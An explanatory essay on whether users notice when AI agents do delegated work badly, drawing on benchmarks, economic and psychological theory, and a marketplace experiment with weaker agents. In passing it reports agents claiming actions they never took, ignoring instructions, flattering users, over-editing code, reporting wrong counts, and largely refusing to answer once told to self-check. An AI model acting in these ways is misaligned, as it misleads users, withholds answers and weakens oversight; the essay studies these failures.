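# Whether people notice when an AI agent does delegated work badly

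## What counts as underperforming, and how noticing it is measured

An AI agent is a system, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task in several steps with little or no human input along the way. It may read and write files, run code, search the web or negotiate with someone else's agent. The user, the person who delegates the task and bears the consequences, typically sees the finished work and some account of how the agent did it, and has to decide from these whether to accept it. Such delegation is becoming more common. *Babysitting AI Agents* (Mittal, Neville and colleagues, 2026) cites an Anthropic analysis in which the share of interactions where users delegated a task to Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from 27% in January 2025 to 39% in August 2025.

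One test task in *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) gives an agent the ledger of Hack Club, a non-profit organisation, as a single text file and asks it to split the ledger into separate files by expense category. The agent might stop halfway with an error message, which is a visible failure. Or it might deliver a tidy set of files in which one payment is in the wrong category and another has lost a digit. This is a silent defect, because no error message appears, no check fails, and the work looks finished.

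A result can also be worse than it could have been even when every entry is correct. Suppose the agent put forty doubtful payments in a file called "miscellaneous", which the instruction allowed, but another agent would have looked them up in the organisation's chart of accounts and sorted them properly. The first agent's result is acceptable in itself, but it counts as a comparative shortfall.

The user needs to know very different things to notice the problem in each of these cases. The error message requires no further knowledge. To spot the misfiled payment, she has to know what the task required and, in practice, compare the new files with the old ledger. Even that comparison won't show her that another agent would have handled the forty miscellaneous payments better. She would have to run the other agent, or see the results of someone who had. "Underperformance" here means work that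 is wrong by the standard of the task, or worse than another available agent would have done. It may or may not be deliberate on the agent's part, and the user sees the same result either way.

*When Models Edit Too Much* (2026) measures a comparative shortfall in how models repair programs, using programs for which the researchers already knew the smallest sufficient repair. GPT-5.5, in its "High" setting, fixed 82.3% of the programs, but its excess changes were more than four times those of Claude Opus 4.7. A user who sees the tests pass has no particular reason to suspect that a much smaller edit would have worked.

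Users complain about a wider range of things. Mittal and colleagues identified 23 kinds of "delegation failure" in 163,487 Reddit posts about AI agents, excluding cases where the agent simply couldn't solve the problem. The most common kind, at 15.4% of the failures they extracted, was an agent that kept running without making progress. Ignoring an explicit instruction came next (13.0%), and 10.3% involved agents that reported actions they had never taken. These percentages only cover failures that people noticed and thought worth posting about, so they are a poor guide to what people missed.

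### Detection, false alarms and calibration

To measure whether people notice bad work, an experimenter must have them judge a mix of results already known to be faulty or correct. The detection rate is the share of faulty results that people identify as faulty. The false-alarm rate is the share of correct results that they identify as faulty.

Suppose an agent delivers 100 results, 10 of them faulty. A reviewer catches 40% of the faulty ones and wrongly flags 10% of the good ones.

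| | Flagged | Accepted | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty | 4 | 6 | 10 |
| Good | 9 | 81 | 90 |
| Total | 13 | 87 | 100 |

A reviewer checks 100 results, 10 of which are faulty. She catches four of the faulty results, misses six and wrongly flags nine good ones. Of the 87 results she accepts, 6 (6.9%) are faulty. Without review, the share would have been 10%, so she reduced it by less than a third, and 9 of her 13 flags were wrong.

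The share of accepted work that is faulty also depends on how often the agent fails. Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* reports that the model was 79.5% accurate on a set of airline customer-service tasks, which means about 20 in 100 results were faulty. If the same reviewer checked that agent's work and her two rates stayed the same, roughly 15% of what she accepted would be faulty.

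A detection rate means little by itself, since a person who flags everything catches every fault. Researchers therefore often combine the two rates into a single measure of sensitivity, written *d′* ("d-prime"), which comes from signal detection theory:

*d′* = z(detection rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

Here z(p) is the point on the standard bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle, that has the share p of the curve's area to its left. So z(50%) is 0, z(40%) is about −0.25 and z(10%) is about −1.28. The reviewer's *d′* is −0.25 − (−1.28) = 1.03.

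The formula is based on the idea that every result arouses some suspicion, faulty results arouse more on average, and the reviewer flags any result whose suspicion level exceeds her threshold. If suspicion has the same bell-shaped spread for good and faulty results, *d′* is the distance between the two averages in standard deviations. A *d′* of zero means she can't tell good work from bad. Someone who flagged 40% of the results at random would catch four faults on average, the same number she caught, but would also flag 36 good results.

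A more suspicious reviewer isn't necessarily a better one. If our reviewer lowered her threshold until she caught 80% of the faults, with *d′* still at 1.03, she would also flag about 43% of the good results, or about 38 of the 90, and someone would have to recheck them all. Sending correct work back can also spoil it. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (2026) is about agents that damage correct work after being falsely accused of an error.

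Calibration is a separate measure of how closely a person's confidence matches how often they are right. If someone is well calibrated, forty of every fifty judgements they make with 80% confidence should be correct. A person can be well calibrated and still notice no bad work. Suppose 90 of 100 results are good, and a man accepts all 100 unread, 90% sure of each. He is perfectly calibrated and makes 90 correct judgements, more than the 85 made by the reviewer who checked the results, but his detection rate is zero.

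### Why satisfaction, trust and confidence are not detection

Asking users how satisfied they are, how much they trust an agent or how confident they are in its result is much easier than testing whether they notice faults, but the answers don't measure detection. A fault that users miss won't make them dissatisfied, so they can be satisfied with either good work or bad work that went unnoticed. In the marketplace experiment discussed later, people with a weaker agent were as satisfied as the others. Trust is an expectation about the agent, and may rest on results whose faults the user overlooked. Confidence is informative only when compared with whether the result is actually correct. Asking users about their checking has a similar weakness, which is why the experiments with faults planted in code distinguish perceived, behavioural and effective oversight.

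Memory is also a poor guide to which failures people have experienced. Mittal and colleagues asked 73 experienced users to recall a time an agent had failed them. Only 36 described a specific failure, and their accounts covered 14 of the 23 kinds. Each participant then read scenarios illustrating five of the kinds, and every kind was familiar to at least one participant. Thirteen of the 16 people who read about excessive flattery or apology had experienced it, though nobody had mentioned it before reading the scenarios. Across the 23 kinds, how often people recalled a failure was essentially unrelated to how often they reported having experienced it (a rank correlation of −0.06).

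The same participants rated how serious each failure was and how easy it would be to notice, and they considered the most severe failures the hardest to notice. These ratings are opinions about noticing, because participants had just read a description of each failure and didn't have to find it themselves. Only 4 of 17 reported encountering an agent that appeared to succeed without doing what the user wanted. Such failures may be rare, or people may seldom catch them. The second explanation fits another result: more participants reported having experienced the kinds of failure they rated easier to notice.

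### How much there is to notice

Whether users can detect silent errors would matter little if agents rarely made them. The study that supplied the ledger gives some idea of the scale of these errors. Laban and colleagues at Microsoft Research measured how much repeated delegated editing damages documents. They used edits that can be undone, so experts didn't have to write a correct answer for each one. A model splits the ledger into files by category, then merges them back into one in date order in a new session with no memory of the first. A perfect model would return the original ledger, so any difference in content is damage.

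Ten of these round trips in sequence make 20 interactions. The benchmark, DELEGATE-52, has 310 sets of documents from 52 fields of work, including accounting, crystallography and music notation. Each set also contains related files that aren't needed for the edits, as a real folder would. For every field, the researchers wrote a program that breaks a document into its parts and scores how much of the content survives, from 0 to 100%. Changing 200 g of butter to 800 g in a recipe lowers the score, but changing it to 0.2 kg does not.

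They tested 19 models: twelve from OpenAI, from GPT-4o to GPT-5.4, and others from Anthropic, Google, Mistral, xAI and Moonshot. All of them damaged the documents. The average loss after 20 interactions was 50%, and about 25% for the three best. Some of the results:

| Model | Score after 2 interactions | Score after 20 | Runs with at least one large error by 20 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 38.1% |
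| Claude 4.6 Opus | 94.2% | 73.1% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 55.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.5% | 48.3% | 71.5% |
| GPT-4o | 45.6% | 14.7% | 96.4% |

A "large error" is a loss of at least 10 points in a single round trip. Such errors account for about 80% of all the damage. A document comes through several edits almost intact and then loses a great deal in one, so a user who spot-checks one edit will quite likely pick a good one. A short trial can also mislead. GPT-5 and Kimi K2.5 scored about the same after two interactions (91.5% and 91.1%) but differed widely after twenty (48.3% and 64.1%).

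The kind of damage also varies with the strength of the model. Weaker models mostly delete content, while the damage from the strongest ones is mostly content that is still there but wrong. I expect wrong content to be harder to notice, since nothing is missing, but the study did not test people on it. It did test GPT-5.4 as a judge of whether the original and returned documents had the same meaning. On pairs of similar length, the judge's ratings agreed only moderately with the purpose-built scores (a rank correlation of 0.47), and model judges tended to be too generous to documents that looked superficially right.

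Programming was the big exception, with 17 of the 19 models preserving Python content essentially without loss. The researchers set the threshold for readiness at a score of 98% after 20 interactions. Gemini 3.1 Pro, the best model overall, reached it in only 11 of the 52 fields.

The 25% is a stress-test result and shouldn't be read as the damage an ordinary user suffers. Laban, Schnabel and Neville describe the benchmark as a stress test in Microsoft Research's *Further Notes on Our Recent Research on AI Delegation and Long-Horizon Reliability* (2026), and point out that it measured neither task completion nor user satisfaction. Commercial systems can add verification and specialised tools that reduce the damage. In the main experiment the models had no tools and rewrote the documents directly, so strictly speaking they weren't agents. When the researchers gave four OpenAI models a basic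 set of tools, scores fell by a further 6 points on average, but Microsoft Research cautions against treating that simple set-up as representative of production systems.

The method covers only edits that can be reversed, and it can't show whether an error arose in making the edit or in undoing it. The test was also easier than real work, partly because the documents were short. With GPT-5.4, the final score fell from 91.4% for documents of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments) to 59.9% for documents of about 10,000. The models also carried out only part of the instruction in roughly one step in six, which probably made the edit easier to undo and raised the score.

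The results are also ageing. GPT-5.4 dates from March 2026, and nobody appears to have published DELEGATE-52 scores for later models. OpenAI's models went from 14.7% to 71.5% on the benchmark in 16 months, so today's best models would probably score higher than the table suggests, though it is unclear by how much.

Other tests do include newer models, which still make errors. In *Is Your Long-Horizon Benchmark Really Deep?* (2026), Claude Sonnet 5.5 completed 47% of a set of long command-line tasks and GPT-6.1 Sol completed 44%. Sonnet 5.5 got through an average segment of a task 88% of the time, which compounds to just under half over six segments. *NetlistBench* (2026) shows a similar decline on circuit files, where a Claude model's accuracy dropped from 80% with 3 linked edits to 26% with 15. These pass rates don't measure how many of the failures a user would have seen immediately.

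*Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026) tests how three frontier models handle silent defects. When a software tool failed without an error message, the models reported a wrong count in 59.0% to 89.4% of the affected runs, with GPT-5.6 Sol the worst. The faults were planted, so these rates don't measure how often tools fail this way. Instructing the models to run a check themselves cut the wrong answers to 4.5%. It also cut their accuracy on runs with no fault from 92.1% to 20.4%, apparently because they mostly refused to answer, so the false-alarm problem occurs on the agent's side too.

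## Why theory predicts that users will miss failures

Long before AI agents existed, economists and psychologists studied people who rely on work they can't easily judge. Their theories predict, for different reasons, that users will miss many silent defects. A user may lack the knowledge to recognise a defect, she may be able to find it but have better uses for her time, or she may look straight at it without noticing it.

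### Work the user can't judge

In economics, the principal-agent problem arises when one person (the principal) delegates work to an agent, human or machine, whose ability or effort she can't fully observe. A shop owner who can't watch her salesman all day can pay him a commission, so that he gains from working hard even when she isn't watching. But paying for results works only if the principal can tell what the results are.

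Buyers can't always judge the quality of what they buy. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter (2011), in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, give clothes as an example of goods that people inspect before buying, and wine as an example of goods whose quality they discover by consuming them. Darby and Karni (1973), in *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, identified a third kind, credence goods, whose quality the buyer can't judge even after the purchase. Car repairs are a typical case. If the car runs again, the owner knows the fault is gone, but not whether the car needed a new engine.

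In *On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (2006), Dulleck and Kerschbamer distinguish three ways such a purchase can go wrong. In undertreatment, the mechanic makes a quick adjustment when the car needs a new engine. In overtreatment, the mechanic replaces the engine when an adjustment would have been enough. In overcharging, the mechanic bills for a new engine after making only an adjustment.

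All three have rough counterparts in agents' work. A model that repairs a program with a far larger edit than necessary has overtreated it, and an agent that reports an action it never took resembles the overcharging mechanic. A silent defect is a kind of undertreatment, but it is harder to notice than in the economic model. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume that the customer can see afterwards whether the problem persists. Someone whose agent has put a payment in the wrong file can't tell that anything is wrong without checking.

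How well the theory fits depends on the task:

| Delegated task | What the user can judge afterwards | Credence good? |
|---|---|---|
| Book a restaurant table | Whether the booking exists, at the latest when she arrives | No |
| Repair a program that has thorough tests | Whether it works, but not whether a smaller repair would have worked | Partly |
| Split a ledger by category | Every entry, if she compares it with the original | Only if she can't afford the time |
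| Negotiate the price of a used car | The price, but not what a better negotiator would have got | Yes |
| Advise on whether a contract is enforceable | Very little, unless she knows the law or ends up in court | Yes |

Whether delegated work is a credence good also depends on the user. Dulleck and Kerschbamer note that a customer who can diagnose the problem himself may not face a credence good, and they cite a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than a doctor or a member of a doctor's family. This is only suggestive, because doctors' families may differ from other people in more than medical knowledge. Similarly, an experienced programmer can read a short script that a novice has to take on trust. Expertise helps less with comparative shortfalls.

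The theory's account of incentives applies less well to AI agents. A mechanic does unnecessary repairs because he profits from them, but a language model collects no fee, and the document damage in DELEGATE-52 happened without any motive. The company selling the agent may profit from unnecessary work if it charges by usage, but that is separate from whether the user notices.

Dulleck and Kerschbamer also show that the market can keep experts honest under certain conditions, one of which is that customers can either verify which treatment they received or hold the expert liable for an insufficient one. A customer can verify a repair by asking the mechanic for the old part. The closest equivalent for an agent is a list of every change it made to a file. The list exposes actions the agent reported but never took, but the user still has to know whether the changes were right. Liability doesn't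 require the user to understand the work, but somebody has to establish that it failed. *From Digital Distrust to Codified Honesty* (2025) describes liability as the one institution that reliably sustains trade in credence goods, but adds that real markets enforce it imperfectly.

### When checking costs more than it saves

Many delegated tasks aren't credence goods in the strict sense, since the user could find the fault if she spent long enough looking. Huang, Xiao and Vishnoi (2026), in *Delegation and Verification Under AI*, a paper presented at the machine-learning conference ICML, model how much time a rational worker would spend. The worker hands a task to an AI with probability *d* and puts effort *s* into checking what comes back. The task can then succeed in three ways: she does it herself, the AI gets it right, or the AI gets it wrong and she notices and redoes it correctly. The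 probability of success is therefore

*p(d, s)* = (1 − *d*)*p_w* + *d p_a* + *d*(1 − *p_a*) *φ(s) p_w*

where *p_w* is the worker's own success rate, *p_a* is the AI's, and *φ(s)* is her detection rate for a given amount of checking. With no checking the detection rate is zero. It rises with effort, but each extra unit of effort adds less than the one before. One formula with this shape is *φ(s)* = 1 − exp(−*αs*), where a higher *α* means a worker who is better at finding errors.

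A simplified case shows what this implies. The numbers are illustrative and don't come from any data. Suppose the user delegates everything (*d* = 1), a successful task is worth 100, a minute of her time costs 1, and she succeeds at 80% of the tasks she redoes. Her detection rate after *s* minutes is 1 − exp(−*ks*) with *k* = 0.1, so ten minutes of checking would catch about 63% of failures. Leaving aside the cost of redoing the work, the expected value of a task is

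*V(s)* = 100 [*p_a* + 0.8(1 − *p_a*)(1 − e^(−0.1*s*))] − *s*

Checking for slightly longer brings in 8(1 − *p_a*)e^(−0.1*s*) per minute and costs 1 per minute. She should stop when the two are equal, which gives

*s\** = 10 ln[8(1 − *p_a*)]

If 8(1 − *p_a*) is below 1, users lose more than they gain from even the first moment of checking, so the best *s* is zero.

| | Agent right 60% of the time | Agent right 90% of the time |
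|---|---|---|
| Gain per minute when she starts checking | 3.2 | 0.8 |
| Best checking time | 11.6 minutes | 0 |
| Detection rate | 69% | 0% |
| Tasks ending in an undetected failure | 12.5% | 10% |

The second agent fails a quarter as often as the first, but undetected failures barely fall because the user has stopped checking. Under these assumptions, if an agent fails on more than 12.5% of tasks, the user checks just long enough to catch the excess, so exactly 12.5% of tasks end in an undetected failure. Raising the agent's success rate from 60% to 87.5% would save her time and a lot of repair work, but she would overlook as many failures as before.

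Checking is less worthwhile when the model includes the effort of redoing the work, as Huang and colleagues' model does. If a repair takes 30 minutes, catching a failure is worth 50 rather than 80. With the 60% agent, the user then checks for only 6.9 minutes, and 20% of tasks end in an undetected failure.

The user in this example also knows exactly how reliable her agent is. If she believed that the 60% agent was right 90% of the time, she wouldn't check at all, and 40% of her tasks would end in an undetected failure. In an extension of Huang and colleagues' model, workers who overestimate the AI also more often delegate too much. A later section covers the evidence on how well people learn an agent's reliability, including an experiment with recruiters who had better or worse AI.

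#### Whose costs and whose losses

The paper's main argument is that a worker can check an AI's work too little for her employer's interests, even if she makes no mistake about the AI. She weighs her own effort against what success and failure mean for her. Her employer usually has more at stake in the result and bears only part of the burden of her effort, so the employer may benefit from more checking than is best for her.

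Suppose that in the illustrative case, success is worth 300 to the employer and a minute of checking still costs 1. The employer would want her to spend 8.8 minutes checking each task from the agent that succeeds 90% of the time, which would reduce undetected failures from 10% to about 4% of tasks, but she spends none. With the agent that succeeds 60% of the time, the employer would want her to spend 22.6 minutes per task, but she spends 11.6.

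A better AI can even make the employer worse off. In the paper's numerical example, the worker succeeds at 75% of tasks and the AI at 65%. A fast worker who can't spot any of the AI's errors does the work by hand, because the AI would save her too little effort to make up for its extra failures. By the paper's formulas, her work is then worth 7.2 units to her employer. If the AI's success rate rises to 70%, it is still less accurate than she is, but the gap is small enough that she prefers to hand everything over unchecked, and the value to her employer falls to 6.2. The change is abrupt because her payoff in the model is proportional to how much she delegates, so she delegates either everything or nothing.

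There is little evidence that real people behave this way. Huang and colleagues show how to fit the model to data, using one clinician's readings of 38 chest X-ray cases, where success meant agreeing with experts on all 14 possible findings. The clinician alone succeeded in 44.7% of cases and the AI alone in 36.8%. With the AI's help, the clinician succeeded in 39.5% and took about a third less time. Huang and colleagues infer from these results that the clinician caught about 9% of the AI's errors. But the difference between 36.8% and 39.5% is a single case, and the paper presents the exercise as an illustration, not a test.

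The model also has no false alarms, so checking never leads the worker to redo a correct task, and it covers only one task at a time. In their ICML slides, Huang and colleagues list learning and skill loss among the things still to be added. If a user who delegates everything gradually gets worse at finding errors, her *k* falls, and checking becomes even less worthwhile.

### Looking and still missing

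Bainbridge (1983) already raised loss of skill as a main concern in *Ironies of Automation*, which is about people who supervise automatic control systems in industrial plants and aircraft. Engineers install such a system because it does the job better than the operator, then ask the operator to make sure it is working. Bainbridge called this an impossible task. The operator can't follow in real time a computer that decides faster and uses more factors, and so can only judge whether its decisions look acceptable. If the computer is there because human judgement wasn't good enough, it is unclear what the operator should base that assessment on.

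Someone who asks an agent for an analysis she couldn't have done herself is in much the same position. Making her approve each step may not help much either. Bainbridge noted that plants had operators write a log to keep them attentive, but that people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. She also warned that automatic control can hide a developing fault by compensating for it until the fault is out of control, and concluded that "automatic systems should fail obviously", which an agent does not do when its defects are silent. *The ironies of automation still going strong at 30* revisits her argument and finds that technology has become faster and more reliable while the ironies remain.

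Her best-known point, for which she cited experiments on vigilance, is that even a highly motivated person can't keep watching a display on which very little happens for more than about half an hour. This applies to a user who watches an agent work, but less clearly to one who reviews the finished files. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that the signals in vigilance experiments were brief, whereas a medical image stays on the screen until the radiologist moves on. A finished spreadsheet also stays on the screen until the user has finished checking it.

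Later psychologists split the problem into complacency and automation bias. Complacency means monitoring an automated system less than one should, so failures go unnoticed. In *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey (2010) reviewed the experiments and concluded that it occurs when people have several tasks at once and their manual work competes with the automated task for attention. This is discouraging for AI agents, since people often delegate a task so that they can do something else in the meantime. In an experiment described in *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people caught more failures when the automation was less reliable, though still fewer than when they did the task by hand.

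Automation bias is the habit of relying on a machine's output instead of looking into the matter oneself. The standard definition, which *Michael is better than Mehmet* quotes from Mosier and colleagues, covers two kinds of error. In an omission error, the person overlooks a problem because the machine didn't flag it, such as a missing payment that the agent's summary doesn't mention. In a commission error, the person follows a wrong recommendation, for example by paying an invoice that the agent mistakenly approved.

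#### Rare faults

People are also more likely to miss things that are rare. In visual search experiments, participants look at a series of images and report whether each contains a target, such as a weapon in a suitcase. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* cites a simulated baggage check in which cutting the share of bags with a target from 50% to 1% quadrupled the miss rate. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, when targets appear in at most 10% of images, untrained observers can miss 40% or more of them. Training doesn't remove the effect. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* cites studies that found it in radiologists and airport screeners.

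If this carries over to agents, each failure becomes harder to catch as agents improve. The total amount of bad work that gets through could still fall. In the baggage example, the miss rate quadrupled while targets became fifty times rarer, so the number of missed targets per hundred bags fell by 92%. A user with a very reliable agent would accept less faulty work in total, but she would be less likely to catch a serious failure when one occurred.

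The effect may not carry over fully to users reviewing an agent's work. Participants in these experiments know what they are looking for and make many quick judgements in a row. A user usually doesn't know what form a fault would take, which should make it harder to find. But she can also check the work in ways a baggage screener can't, such as running a test or adding up a column.

### Telling neglect from lapses of attention

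A user who accepts a bad result may have decided checking wasn't worthwhile, or may have checked and missed the fault. Her detection rate alone doesn't show which. Complacency is defined as monitoring less than some normative standard requires. The user who never checks the 90% agent in the illustrative case isn't complacent, because zero minutes is the right amount for her. She would be complacent if she spent only three minutes on work from the 60% agent. In practice, complacency is hard to distinguish from a reasonable decision to check less, and *From Trust in Automation to Decision Neuroscience* notes that people under a high workload often consciously decide to rely on automation they know to be imperfect.

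The most direct evidence would be a record of what the user looked at. If she never opened the file containing the fault, that points to neglect, whereas if she had the faulty line on her screen for twenty seconds and went on, that looks like a lapse. Asking her how likely the result is to be wrong, before revealing the answer, also helps. A user who rationally skipped the check should give roughly the agent's known failure rate, 10% in the example, while one whose attention lapsed should give a lower figure because she thinks she has checked.

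An experimenter can also raise the stakes. If success were worth 200 instead of 100, the user of the 90% agent should start spending 4.7 minutes per task on checking, and undetected failures should fall from 10% to 6.25%. If users miss failures because their attention lapses, higher stakes should make much less difference. Visual search experiments have tried something similar, with mixed results. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* (2023) found that an unequal distribution of rewards made people faster and more accurate at detecting rare targets, but when reward and rarity had opposing effects, the effect of rarity was stronger.

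Other results suggest that much of the rare-target effect is involuntary. If people missed rare targets because they decided to stop looking early, making them take longer should help. Wolfe and colleagues tried this along with six other remedies, and it didn't help, according to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*. The only remedy that improved detection was inserting bursts of images in which targets were common and participants learned whether they had been right. This also produced more false alarms, so participants may simply have lowered their threshold for reporting a target. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) tested 60 people with targets in either 10% or 50% of trials. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, they attribute the misses mainly to wandering attention. For moving displays, *Activation thresholds, not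 quitting thresholds, account for the low prevalence effect* explains the effect by a higher threshold for noticing the target rather than by giving up early.

None of these participants were supervising an AI agent, and the balance may be different for someone with a deadline and forty files to review. It would also be useful to know how long users stay careful after a visible failure, and the experiments with faults planted in code are relevant to this. A user who rationally lowers her estimate of the agent's reliability should keep checking more until she has reason to revise it again. If the failure only startled her into paying attention, she should return to her old habits sooner.

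A user can also check attentively but use the wrong check. The 36 participants in *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) tested the agent's code and looked at what it produced, but they didn't run the check that would have revealed the hidden fault. In the model, such a user has a *k* close to zero for that fault, so higher stakes or better concentration would help her little unless she changed what she checked.

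## The marketplace experiment in which some people had a weaker agent

When an agent negotiates a price, the result is a credence good. Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) provides the most direct evidence so far on whether people notice a worse deal. For a week in December 2025, AI agents ran a classified market for staff at the company's San Francisco office, and the researchers secretly gave some people a weaker agent than others. Those with the weaker agent made fewer deals at worse prices, but they answered a survey afterwards much like everyone else. They may not have noticed, as the usual summary says, but the experiment was too small to show this, and most of the survey questions were about something else.

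### How the market worked

Sixty-nine employees volunteered. Claude, Anthropic's AI model, interviewed each of them for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to sell and buy, at what prices, and how their agent should behave. The researchers turned the answers into written instructions for that person's agent. Everyone had a budget of $100, which they received afterwards as a gift card, plus what they had earned and minus what they had spent. The agents then posted listings, made offers and closed deals on Slack, the company's chat system, without asking anyone for approval. People couldn't step in once the bargaining started.

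The researchers ran the market four times in parallel, with the same people and the same goods on offer:

| Market | Agents | Visible to staff on Slack | Goods really changed hands |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | All Claude Opus 4.5 | Yes | Yes |
| B | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | Yes | No |
| C | Opus 4.5 or Haiku 4.5, at random | No | No |
| D | All Claude Opus 4.5 | No | No |

Opus 4.5 was then Anthropic's frontier model and Haiku 4.5 its smallest. In markets B and C, each participant was equally likely to get either model. The blogger dgallitelli, who went through the study's statistical appendix, reports that the assignments in the two markets were independent, so the same person could have Opus in one and Haiku in the other.

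After the bargaining, the researchers showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets. The survey asked them to rank the four bundles from best to worst, and to rate individual deals for fairness and satisfaction. Participants still didn't know which market was real or how the markets differed. Of the 69 participants, 61 got as far as the ranking and 52 finished the survey. They learned that market A was the real one only after the survey, and then brought in the goods for its 186 deals, worth just over $4,000 in total.

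### What the weaker agent cost

The clearest difference was in the number of deals. In the two mixed markets, participants completed an estimated 2.07 more deals with Opus than with Haiku (*p* = 0.001). If the model made no difference, a gap at least this large would occur in about one in a thousand such experiments. The estimate compares each person with themselves, so it doesn't depend on who had the more desirable belongings.

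Anthropic compared prices for the 161 items that sold at least twice across the four markets. An Opus seller got $2.68 more for the same item than a Haiku seller (*p* = 0.030), and an Opus buyer paid $2.45 less than a Haiku buyer (*p* = 0.015). The median price was $12 (the mean was $20.05), so the weaker agent cost its user roughly a fifth of the median price on each deal. For the 44 items that Opus sold in one mixed market and Haiku sold in the other, Opus got $3.64 more on average (*p* = 0.011).

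The price gap was much larger for some items. Opus listed a lab-grown ruby at $60, and several buyers bid it up to $65. Haiku listed the same ruby at $40 and accepted $35. Opus sold a broken folding bike for $65, while Haiku sold it for the same seller to the same buyer for $38.

The average price also depended on which models faced each other. dgallitelli gives these figures for the mixed markets, taken from the appendix:

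| Seller's agent | Buyer's agent | Average price | Deals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus | Opus | $18.63 | 115 |
| Opus | Haiku | $24.18 | 93 |
| Haiku | Opus | $18.84 | 104 |
| Haiku | Haiku | $19.69 | 52 |

Haiku buyers paid Opus sellers about 30% more on average than Opus buyers did, and this is the only price that stands out. But the averages cover different goods, so part of the gap may come from what the agents happened to trade.

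Anthropic acknowledges that even the same-item comparisons have a weakness. Although people were assigned models at random, the deals that took place weren't random. If Opus was better at finding promising buyers, the estimates overstate how much better it was at bargaining with any given buyer. The difference in the number of deals doesn't have this problem. The evidence that Opus made any single item more likely to sell is weaker (about 7 percentage points, *p* = 0.057). According to dgallitelli, the researchers didn't register their analysis in advance and haven't released the data, so outsiders can't check how much the results depend on the choice of analysis.

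It is also an assumption that people wanted more deals and better prices. One participant's agent bought him the same snowboard he already owned, which counts as a completed deal. Another participant, Mark, told Claude in his interview that he was trading with colleagues and wanted to seem nice, not like a haggler. If his agent sold something for $3 less than it might have, he could reasonably think it was following his instructions.

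Participants who told their agents to bargain aggressively did not get clearly better prices. Sellers who did so got about $6 more per item, but they had also named asking prices about $26 higher in the interview. After adjusting for this, the advantage shrank to $0.95, which was not statistically significant (*p* = 0.275). Buyers who asked for aggressive bargaining paid no less than others. Yet the agents could follow instructions about style very closely. One participant, Rowan, asked for an exasperated cowboy down on his luck, and his agent kept up the act throughout its negotiations. A user who reads that exchange can see that the agent followed the style instruction, but can't tell whether another agent would have got the bike for less.

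### What the survey can and can't show

On the face of it, people's ratings hardly registered the gap:

| Measure | Result |
|---|---|
| Fairness of deals, 1 to 7, with 4 as the neutral middle | 4.05 with Opus, 4.06 with Haiku |
| Satisfaction with deals, 1 to 7 | 0.217 higher with Opus (*p* = 0.378) |
| Ranking by people who had each model once in the mixed markets | 17 put their Opus market higher, 11 their Haiku market (*p* = 0.345) |

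The Decoder's *Anthropic says stronger AI models cut better deals* concluded that people with weaker agents "had no idea they were losing out". Anthropic calls the inequality "imperceptible" in one place, but elsewhere says only that participants didn't seem to notice, and adds that it hadn't designed the experiment to examine this closely.

The ranking is the most informative of the three results because the same person judged both models' work. If the model didn't affect the rankings, each of the 28 people would be equally likely to favour either market, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 11 would occur in 34.5% of such experiments, so the result is no evidence that people noticed. At least 20 of the 28 would have had to prefer Opus for the result to reach the usual 5% threshold.

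But suppose people do notice a little, and 61% of them would prefer the Opus result, the same share as in the sample. A group of 28 would then produce the 20 or more votes for Opus needed for a significant result only about 17% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a preference of this size, the researchers would have needed about 170 people who had experienced both models. With 28, they would have had that chance only if about 76% of people preferred Opus.

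The 95% confidence interval for the share of people who prefer the Opus result runs from roughly 40% to just under 80%. Choosing the better of two options 61% of the time corresponds to a sensitivity (*d′*) of about 0.38 (the square root of 2 times z(61%)), compared with 1.03 for the reviewer in the earlier example. The data are compatible with both her level of sensitivity and no sensitivity at all.

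The estimated difference in satisfaction ratings is nearly as uncertain. The estimate and its *p*-value imply a standard error of about 0.25 points, so the true difference could lie between roughly −0.3 and +0.7 on the seven-point scale. The survey therefore can't rule out a gap of half a point, which would be quite noticeable.

The fairness ratings are the best evidence that people didn't notice, since the two averages are nearly identical, but it's less clear what the ratings measure. The scale runs from "unfair to one party" to "unfair to the other". If the two ends stood for buyer and seller, a better agent would shift the rating one way when it sold and the other way when it bought, so the average could stay at 4 even if people saw every advantage. If the ends stood for the participant and the other side, fairness still isn't the same as getting the best available price. A seller might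 consider $38 fair for a ten-year-old bike that needs repairs, without knowing that another agent could have got $65.

#### Seeing all four results at once

The strongest point in favour of the usual summary is that these participants had far more information than an ordinary user. They saw the results for their belongings in four markets side by side, while someone who sends one agent to sell a bike sees only one price. If the participants couldn't tell good representation from bad, a user with a single result would presumably do no better.

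However, the same display makes it harder to say what "noticing" means here. A seller who sees her bike listed at $65 in one market and $38 in another has both prices in front of her, so she doesn't have to detect the difference. If she ranks the second bundle higher, she may not have compared the prices, or she may have preferred something else in that bundle, such as the books. The ranking reflects her overall preference, which depends only partly on the $27 loss on the bike.

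The 11 people who preferred their Haiku market may have been right. Opus did better on average, but some individuals could still have done better with Haiku. To find out whether people misjudged their results, the researchers would have to compare each person's ranking with what each bundle was worth to that person.

The survey also didn't tell participants that some agents were weaker, so they had no reason to look for signs of it. If the researchers had explained this and asked each person in which of the mixed markets, if any, they had the weaker model, the answers would have given a detection rate and a false-alarm rate. The experiment does show that people with a weaker agent didn't complain unprompted, which matters for any company that relies on complaints to find out about bad work.

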